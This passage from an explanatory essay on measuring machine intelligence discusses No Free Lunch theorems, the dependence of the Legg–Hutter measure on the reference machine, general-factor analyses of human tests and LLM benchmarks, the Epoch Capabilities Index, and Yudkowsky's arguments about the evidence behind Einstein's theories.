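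Suppose, for example, that there are four doors, and each may or may not have a coin behind it, which makes 16 possible arrangements. A searcher opens door 2 and finds a coin. Of the eight arrangements with a coin there, four also have one behind door 1 and four do not, and the same is true of doors 3 and 4. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, the first coin gives no information about the others, and every rule for choosing the next door does equally well. Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, behind neighbouring doors. If the searcher finds one behind door 2, the other is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3 and cannot be behind door 4, so a rule that tries a neighbouring door next does better than one that tries door 4.

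The theorems also cover methods that nobody would use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that in a search for the lowest point of a landscape, a method that always climbs does as well, across all possible landscapes, as one that always descends. He also compares two scientists who test the same learning methods on held-back data, one of whom adopts the method that predicted the data best and the other the method that predicted them worst. With no assumption about which problems they will meet, neither policy is better.

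Wolpert calculates a method's expected performance by multiplying its result on each problem by the probability of meeting that problem, then summing over all problems. Υ has the same structure, but with 2^(−K) in place of the probability. Any ranking of search methods needs a weighting of this kind, and Legg and Hutter's is one option.

The theorems do not imply that all methods are equally good on real problems. Wolpert writes that he uses equal weights as a tool for proving results and doesn't claim that real problems are distributed that way. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all methods tie on a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the values within any problem produces another problem in the set. The neighbouring coins fail this condition, because a shuffle can separate them. Igel and Toussaint think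 that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar point about data. Nearly all long sequences have almost the highest possible complexity, but such sequences are extremely uncommon in practice.

Some critics argue that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that they did not weight all environments equally. This answers the objection well but does not justify the weights they chose. Wolpert argues that showing real problems to be unequally likely does not, by itself, establish anything about which method to use, and he regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by decisions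 in many environments. The structure of real problems is decent evidence for giving simple environments more weight, but much weaker evidence for halving the weight with every extra bit of program length, especially since that length depends on the choice of programming language.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer with its own programming language. An environment that takes three bits to describe on one machine may take ten on another.

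Suppose agent P is perfect in environment X and useless in environment Y, agent Q is the reverse, and no other environments count.

| | Complexity of X | Complexity of Y | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Second machine | 10 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

P is 128 times as intelligent as Q on the first machine, and the ratio is reversed on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

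Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Theorists often call this difference small, and it is for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor. Here a difference of seven bits reverses the ranking, and translators between real programming languages are far longer than that.

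The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction than for action. A learner that uses a poor machine to predict a sequence makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent that acts may never recover, because its actions affect what evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes one punishing environment very simple. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so, and will never discover that it could have deviated without losing all future reward.

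Leike and Hutter used this construction to prove that the choice of machine can move an agent's score almost anywhere. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible value on some machine. An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on another. They also describe a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment with two buttons, one of which brings the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

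### Whether natural machines would agree

Nobody would choose these machines in good faith. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple. This is somewhat plausible, because P and Q each depended on a single environment, whereas an agent that does well in thousands of them will gain from some changes in weight and lose from others. The ranking of pairs such as AIXI and an agent that acts at random is therefore likely to be the same across simple machines, but this is much less certain for two capable agents with different strengths.

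The defence also needs a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable probability distribution over machines based on how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The proposal may not even exclude the machine with the empty threat. A version of that machine can run ordinary programs with only ten extra bits and still keep AIXI obedient whenever AIXI expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026)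 argues that any class of machines suited to learning would have to rule out arbitrary weights, but this requirement does not provide a way to find natural machines.

Researchers could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends this for the theory of learning, and argues that the choice of machine matters little if translators for the relevant programs are short. Agreement would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre did for lengths. But changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, whereas switching from metres to feet changes every length by the same factor and keeps their order the same.

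Legg and Hutter still use the measure, though more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they both co-authored, relies on it for the idea of a continuum of intelligence that passes through human-level AI and superintelligence and ends at AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call their use of the score "not literal" and accept that real systems may have uneven abilities. The continuum depends on the machine, since no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999 on the machine with two buttons. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with the procedure that trains a language model. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

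### Tests that approximate the measure

Because no computer can calculate Υ exactly, a practical test has to replace part of the formula. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a finite list of weighted tasks instead, but someone then has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stays closer to the original formula by sampling programs on a reference machine and using them as environments. An IQ test would be easier to give, but according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), simple programs that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 got roughly human scores on such tests.

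The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had developed a computable alternative in 1998, the C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters. For example, a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Complexity is the length of the program that generates the sequence plus the logarithm of its running time, which makes it computable and relates it to the time a search through programs would take. Each question must have one explanation that is clearly simpler than the others, so the right answer depends less on which machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with humans. They object that it requires no action, and that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

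*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single number with two, capability and generality. Capability measures how much an agent can do as tasks get harder, and generality measures how completely it succeeds up to a given difficulty. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks at each of ten levels. One solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. The other solves the five mathematical tasks at every level and none of the rest. Both solve 50 tasks out of 100, but the first is fully general up to its limit and the second is a specialist. Unlike an IQ score, neither measure depends on how other agents perform. Both require a difficulty scale that applies to every kind of task, and a different scale could change the results.

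In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) offers such a scale for sequences, with a language model as the reference machine. A description takes fewer bits when the model assigns its wording a higher probability, so "the kings and queens of England" takes few bits although it stands for a long list. The difficulty of a sequence is the smallest number of bits found for a hint that lets the reference model continue it, plus the logarithm of the amount of text the model processes and generates. The weighting is therefore openly human-centred, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture.

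His procedure began with 151 sequences, of which 51 passed every check when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small language model. Twelve other language models then had to supply the next five terms of each of those 51. Harder sequences had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Measuring difficulty by the hint alone gave −0.78, so including running time barely changed the correlation. Ten of the models also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For those ten, the two measures of ability had a correlation of 0.76.

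Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models as reference machines, which gives some evidence on whether natural machines give similar results. The table lists the difficulty, in bits, at which a model's estimated success rate falls to one third.

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 178 | 283 |
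| GPT-5 nano | 131 | 131 | 219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 97 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 125 | 160 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 9 | 33 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first of the twelve models on every reference machine, and the two weakest models are always far behind. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite swap places between reference machines, as P and Q did. Some of this may be chance, because the approved sequences for each reference machine are different and fairly few. The highest figures for Qwen3-8B are also less reliable, because the estimate of 283 is well above the 190 bits of its hardest approved sequence.

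Hernández-Orallo describes his bits as a ratio scale, and for some pairs of models the ratio is steady. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is about 1.8 times Claude Haiku 4.5's on all three machines. But the ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol's figure to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ranges from 1.4 to 2.0 across the machines.

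## The general factor in human tests and AI benchmarks

Psychologists can combine different abilities into one score by deriving the weights from the test scores themselves, rather than from anyone's judgment of which abilities matter most. The method goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between all the tests the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single variable, which he named g for general intelligence, accounts for the pattern.

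*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later researchers found the positive manifold in many populations and cultures. When different researchers built separate sets of tests and calculated g from each, the results correlated at more than 0.95. People's g scores also predict their education, health and job performance.

### Calculating a general factor

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, shape-matching and memory for digits, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the one who did better on one test will also have done better on a second test about two times in three. If the tests were unrelated, this would happen half the time.

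The first step is to rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 1. The second is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would increase the variance. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½.

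The variance of this sum is ½ × ½ times the total of all the entries in the correlation table. The table has four entries of 1, one for each test's correlation with itself, and twelve of 0.5, so the total is 10 and the variance is 2.5. The weighted sum is the first principal component, and 2.5 is its eigenvalue. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent, of it. The other three components describe contrasts, such as being better at vocabulary than at arithmetic, and account for 12.5 per cent each.

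A test that correlates more strongly with the rest gets a larger weight. The weights therefore depend on how people's scores vary together and on the choice of tests. Adding three more vocabulary tests would increase vocabulary's influence on the component.

The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of n tests has a correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. When r is 0.5, this is 75 per cent for two tests, 62.5 for four and 52.5 for twenty. A high percentage from a few tests therefore implies weaker correlations than the same percentage from many.

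Factor analysis, a related method, divides each score into a part shared with the other tests and a part specific to that test. In the example, the general factor would account for half the variance of each test, and so 50 per cent of the total variance but 100 per cent of the shared variance. The same table can thus yield 62.5, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of total or shared variance. For human tests, Krakauer gives a typical figure of 40 to 60 per cent for the first component.

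### Rival explanations of the same correlations

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is the result of this calculation, from psychological g, a single thing in the mind that causes the correlations. Nearly everyone accepts psychometric g. Spearman also believed in psychological g and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for the cause include the speed or efficiency of the nervous system and a particular network in the brain.

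Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a common cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose each test uses a random half of the elements. Any two tests will then share about a quarter of all the elements, which is half of those each test uses, so their scores will have a correlation of 0.5. Four such tests produce the table in the example, with a first component that explains 62.5 per cent of the variance, although nothing in this mind corresponds to g.

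Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is similar but gives a larger role to general-purpose processes, such as controlling attention, that a great many tests require. Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, instead holds that the correlations arise during development, because abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, so after enough years reading and mathematical ability correlate, even if they were unrelated at the start.

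Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict the same numbers in every cell of the four-test table, so no analysis of the table can decide between them. Interventions would be more informative. If a school taught only vocabulary for a year, mutualism would predict that the gains slowly spread to other abilities. Thomson's theory would predict higher scores on tests that share elements with vocabulary. If there is a common cause, as Spearman proposed, vocabulary might improve alone, unless the lessons also affected that cause.

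The choice between these theories makes little difference to ranking people, since everyone's g score stays the same. It matters more for claims about raising intelligence without limit. If g is a cause, a designer would have one quantity to increase, and all abilities should improve with it. If Thomson was right, the designer would have to improve many separate elements.

### Why a factor cannot place an outsider

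A general factor describes how the members of one population differ. Its weights can produce a score for anything that takes the tests, but that score may mean something quite different for a test-taker from outside the population.

Suppose a pocket calculator takes the four tests. It scores 20 standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic and 4 below average on each of the other three. With weights of ½, its total is (20 − 12)/2, or 4. The standard deviation of this total among people is the square root of 2.5, about 1.6, so the calculator is 2.5 standard deviations above average and outranks more than 99 per cent of people. A person with a total of 4 would probably be good at all four tests, because these abilities are correlated in people. We can't infer the same about the calculator, which is good only at arithmetic.

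This limits how far g can support Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein. Krakauer notes that there is evidence for a general factor in mice, but such a factor ranks mice only against other mice. The strength of a general factor also doesn't show how high the level of ability is. If a hundred copies of one brilliant person took the tests, there would be no real differences between them, and so no general factor to find.

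Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people, and found that people and models struggle with different parts of them.

In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must remember which boxes are already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a list of their previous moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the list, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes were shown only as a picture. Adding a text description, which contained no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. In a test of abstract patterns, people got about 81 per cent right with pictures and 43 per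 cent with text, while the models generally did better with text. These human samples are very small, and the 81 per cent comes from an earlier study. But if pictures make a puzzle easier for people and harder for models, the format can determine which group scores higher.

### The positive manifold in language models

Researchers can look for a general factor among AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between the tests as 0.73, and Krakauer puts the general factor's share of the variance at about 66 per cent. Ilić and Gignac suggested the name "artificial general achievement" because the factor resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

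Those models are now old, but the pattern also appears in recent ones. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers under the same conditions. The snapshot included 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in his study. Each configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance, more than it usually does in human tests.

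Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. This supports Scott Alexander's claim that abilities are correlated in AI systems, and is some evidence that the general factor is more than skill at answering exam questions.

### How much is due to size and release date

If psychologists tested children aged five to fifteen as one group, they would find that arithmetic scores correlate strongly with vocabulary, and also with shoe size, because all three increase with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Studies of language models usually mix models of different sizes and ages, so part of the general factor could reflect bigger and newer models being better at everything.

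Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how much model size contributes to the correlations between tasks. He used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, on 19 tasks that include logic puzzles, identifying jokes and tracking objects as they change hands. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, with a range from 0.11 to 0.93. He then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. This is roughly equivalent to two tasks agreeing on which of two models is better for about 67 per cent of pairs, instead of about 73 per cent.

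Krakauer and Zhu similarly adjusted for release date, since developers often do not publish the size of their best models. The table shows how much of the variance the largest component or factor accounted for before and after each adjustment. The percentages for Kearns are his eigenvalues of 11.70 and 9.34, each divided by the maximum possible value of 19.

| Study | Adjusted for | Before | After |
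|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns, 19 tasks | Model size | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks (shared variance only) | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The drops are similar, but Zhu's is very uncertain. His 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 33 points to a rise of 5, so his main sample is compatible with no change. When he kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24 points.

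Release date cannot account for the whole factor. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in models' scores on the leading factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.7 with release date and nothing else in common, their correlation would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The actual average correlation between benchmarks is 0.79. Krakauer also found that all ten correlations between his five benchmarks stayed positive after he removed the trend over time.

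The adjustment removes some real differences in capability. Later models are more capable because developers have better methods, more data and more computing power. The unadjusted factor is therefore the relevant one for judging how far AI has come since 2023. A company choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted factor, and should expect a single score to be less informative.

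### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest when every developer relied on larger models and more data, and has weakened since they began to specialise. He grouped models by release date and calculated the first component separately for each period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

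| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, data to December 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent is large, but the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what chance would produce. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. A figure of 64 per cent from four models is therefore weak evidence. Krakauer says the result is only descriptive.

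His comparison of the two middle periods is better. Each period had seven models, and with a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions added, the first component fell from 92 to 77 per cent of the variance. Both figures are well above chance. But he tested only whether each period had a general factor, not whether the two periods differed, and replacing one or two models could change either figure considerably.

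The fall could also be due to saturation, in which the differences between models shrink as they approach the top of a benchmark. Luck and faulty questions then account for a larger part of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even if no developer has specialised. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between those periods. Krakauer discusses saturation as a reason old benchmarks become useless for factor analysis, but he attributes the decline to specialisation. Harder benchmarks would help to separate the two explanations. Zhu's newer set gives a first component of 79.4 per cent in 2026, but his benchmarks and models differ too much from Krakauer's for a direct comparison.

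### One ability or several

Studies have found different numbers of factors in language models. Ilić and Gignac found one. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these differences partly to the choice of tests, since psychologists took decades to assemble a set that covers most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different one. Zhu adds that the number found depends as much on the rule for when to stop counting factors as on the data.

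Kearns's thesis shows how easily the number of factors can change with the method of analysis. A standard analysis gave him one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. His own method takes account of model size and also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rather than a straight line, as ability increases. It gave three substantial factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. He attributes this result to separating size from ability, but when he changed only the curve and left size out, he got 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to break up because of the curve.

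In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They favour the structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A structure with separate factors but no general one also scored 0.95, but it fitted the correlations between benchmarks less well.

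Researchers can also test whether several numbers predict scores better than a single number does, rather than counting factors. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each configuration's score on it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks based on practical work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain on average.

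This held only for linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. The single index did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because their predictions were more accurate, but the plan he fixed in advance had not specified which to use. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support from 65 models and 163 tasks. Its method estimates one general ability and several others from a model's answers to a few questions. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points and did better than a method with a single ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

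Krakauer makes the stronger claim that the general factor hides trade-offs. After removing it from his five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that improvement in one area reduces performance in another, which would support Kevin Kelly's argument that no machine can be best at everything.

Most of this results from the arithmetic. Krakauer's five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally variable benchmarks, the correlations must average −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and difficult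 science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school mathematics and programming, at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of skills, but not that gaining one requires losing the other.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known attempt to put a number on general ability in AI models. Calculating principal components requires a full table of scores, but developers stop testing new models on old benchmarks, and old models were never tested on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing.

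Ho and colleagues fill the gaps with a formula like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above scores 88 per cent. With a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

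A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. If an old model did worse than a newer one on an easy benchmark, and the newer one did worse than the newest on a hard benchmark, the formula places all three on one scale.

The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every C and every D doesn't change its results. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and they set both using WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about sentences. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini (a later OpenAI model) 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. They suggest interpreting these numbers by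 comparing them with those of familiar models. For example, o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's value is about 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on that scale, but 1.3 or 1.5 times on the original one, depending on the version of Claude. Neither ratio is meaningful, because the ECI is at best an interval scale. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and shows what score it implies on each benchmark. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142. It scored 78 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

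Equal steps in capability have a definite meaning within the formula. Each extra unit multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark (the part it gets right divided by the part it gets wrong) by the same factor. But this depends on the assumed curve. With a differently shaped curve, the same scores could yield the same order of models with different distances between them. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes this point by comparing the ECI to IQ. Extrapolating the index into the future relies on these distances.

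The main assumption of Ho and colleagues' formula is that a single number can capture capabilities. They write that this "is of course not the case" and that they chose the formula for simplicity. It still works fairly well, explaining on average 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also correlates closely with the length of tasks that models can complete, which was not used to construct it.

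The formula underestimates Anthropic's Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and overestimates them on GeoBench, which uses images. Its errors for Google's Gemini models tend to be the reverse. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham calculated principal components from essentially the same data. The first component roughly matches the ECI. He called the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

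Two models with the same ECI can therefore have quite different strengths. The one with more Claudiness is the better choice for help with software, and the other is better for analysing photographs. Claudiness describes which kinds of task a model is relatively good at, so having more of it does not make a model more or less intelligent overall.

Unlike the score used by Hendrycks and colleagues, the ECI has no hand-chosen weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. They also think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks. If most of the additions had tested vision, Gemini models would probably have moved up relative to Claude models.

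### Shared training data and the choice of tests

Language models also learn from much the same text, which could create a general factor by itself. Thomson's theory applies well here, because the internet contains mathematics, code, history and medicine, and a developer who collects more of it usually gets more of every subject. Models trained on different amounts of text would then differ in general ability even if learning mathematics did not help them with history. Training might instead give models a general reasoning skill that helps with every subject, which would also produce positive correlations between benchmark scores.

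Krakauer tried to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the same benchmarks cluster together in different periods. If they did, the clusters would more likely reflect how models work than which models happened to be in the sample. The results were mixed, and each period had only seven or eight models. A developer could learn more from an experiment, by training two models that are identical except that one never sees program code and then comparing their mathematical ability. Nobody could do this with children, so the causes of a general factor may be easier to find in machines than in people.

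Hardy and colleagues warn that many of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent test-takers would. This makes the results look more precise than they are, but it does not necessarily exaggerate the factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose to 90 per cent.

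The choice of tests may be the hardest influence to remove. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and work to improve on all of them, so commercial priorities can make scores rise together. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that only some current models can do, since a test on which every model gets the same score doesn't help rank them.

That last habit hides any weakness that all models share, such as the inability of GPT-4 and GPT-5 to store long-term memories. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with other scores or used in a factor analysis. The ECI would treat such a test as extremely difficult, and it would barely affect the differences between models. A general factor can therefore account for most of the differences between AI models and still leave out an ability that almost every person has.

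## How faster elimination of hypotheses shortens a search

An index such as the ECI ranks AI models, but it doesn't show how much difference a lead makes. Learning speed might, because anyone can count the attempts a learner needs. A learner that rules out slightly more wrong answers at every step finishes enormously sooner on long problems where that advantage compounds, but gains only a modest lead on other kinds of problem. The size of the lead can be calculated for each kind with simple arithmetic.

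### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that singling out the right answer from 100 million hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 27 halvings reduce 100 million to less than one. If one wrong hypothesis in a million would pass a test, the test supplies only about 20 bits, and roughly a hundred wrong hypotheses will pass it along with the right one.

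Yudkowsky uses this to defend a famous remark by Einstein. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to observe a solar eclipse to test a prediction of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with the theory. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

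Yudkowsky defends Einstein's confidence by arguing that a brain cannot pick the one correct theory out of a hundred million without enough evidence, even if the choice feels like a hunch. Einstein must therefore have had enough evidence to single out the right equations by the time he first wrote them down. He is also unlikely to have had only just enough, such as 29.5 bits of evidence if general relativity took 29.3 to find. He probably had far more, and so had good reason to be confident before the eclipse.

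*Einstein's Speed* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, explains where this evidence could have come from. Einstein had very little new data about gravity, but he knew the other laws of physics and looked for what they had in common. For example, nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. He required a law of gravity to fit the same pattern, which ruled out most conceivable laws before anyone made a new measurement.

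Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction after another. After decades of observing the sky and flying atomic clocks on aeroplanes, they combine the corrections into the equations that Einstein found. Einstein narrowed down the same set of possible theories mostly with evidence that every physicist already had, much as the third baker relied on her years with similar ovens.

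### Whether the successful guesser was lucky

An early commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance*, whom a later reader identifies as Robin Hanson, objects that most theorists wrongly believe they have the right theory. Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". People write essays about the theorist who turned out to be right and forget the others.

Suppose a thousand theorists each choose one of 100 million theories at random. The chance that any of them is right is only about 1 in 100,000, so luck is a poor explanation for a correct choice. But if shared evidence has already reduced the 100 million theories to a thousand, and each theorist picks one of those at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is right.

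The winner in this second story had about 17 of the 27 bits of evidence needed, and the other 10 came from having a thousand people guess. He was right, but his certainty was unjustified, because each of his rivals had equally good reasons for a different theory. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that somebody had narrowed the field greatly, but not that the winner had enough evidence to be sure. The crowd's contribution grows slowly with its size. A million guessers would contribute 20 bits, and it would take about 100 million to contribute all 27.

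Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem in *Einstein's Speed*, where he calls it a priority bias. History records the people who reached the truth first, often on little evidence, and this makes their way of thinking look more reliable than it is. He answers that chance alone cannot explain Einstein's several successes in a row. This is a good reply to the claim that Einstein was only lucky, since two independent successes that each had a probability of one in a thousand would together have a probability of one in a million. But Einstein's successes were not independent, because general relativity grew out of special relativity.

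A fair count also has to include Einstein's failures. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a post on a physicist's blog, points out that he spent decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress. The blogger attributes this to Einstein's background, temperament and interests rather than his age. They were right for the problems he solved, but they eventually led him to a theory that was never going to work. In learning theory terms, his prior fitted some problems very well but was a bad fit for unification.

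The history of general relativity is also less tidy than Yudkowsky's account, in which Einstein got through years of armchair reasoning without making an error that needed experimental evidence to correct. Janssen and Renn explain in *Untying the Knot* (2004) that a surviving notebook shows Einstein considered the right equations about three years before he published them in November 1915. In the spring of 1913 he settled on different equations.

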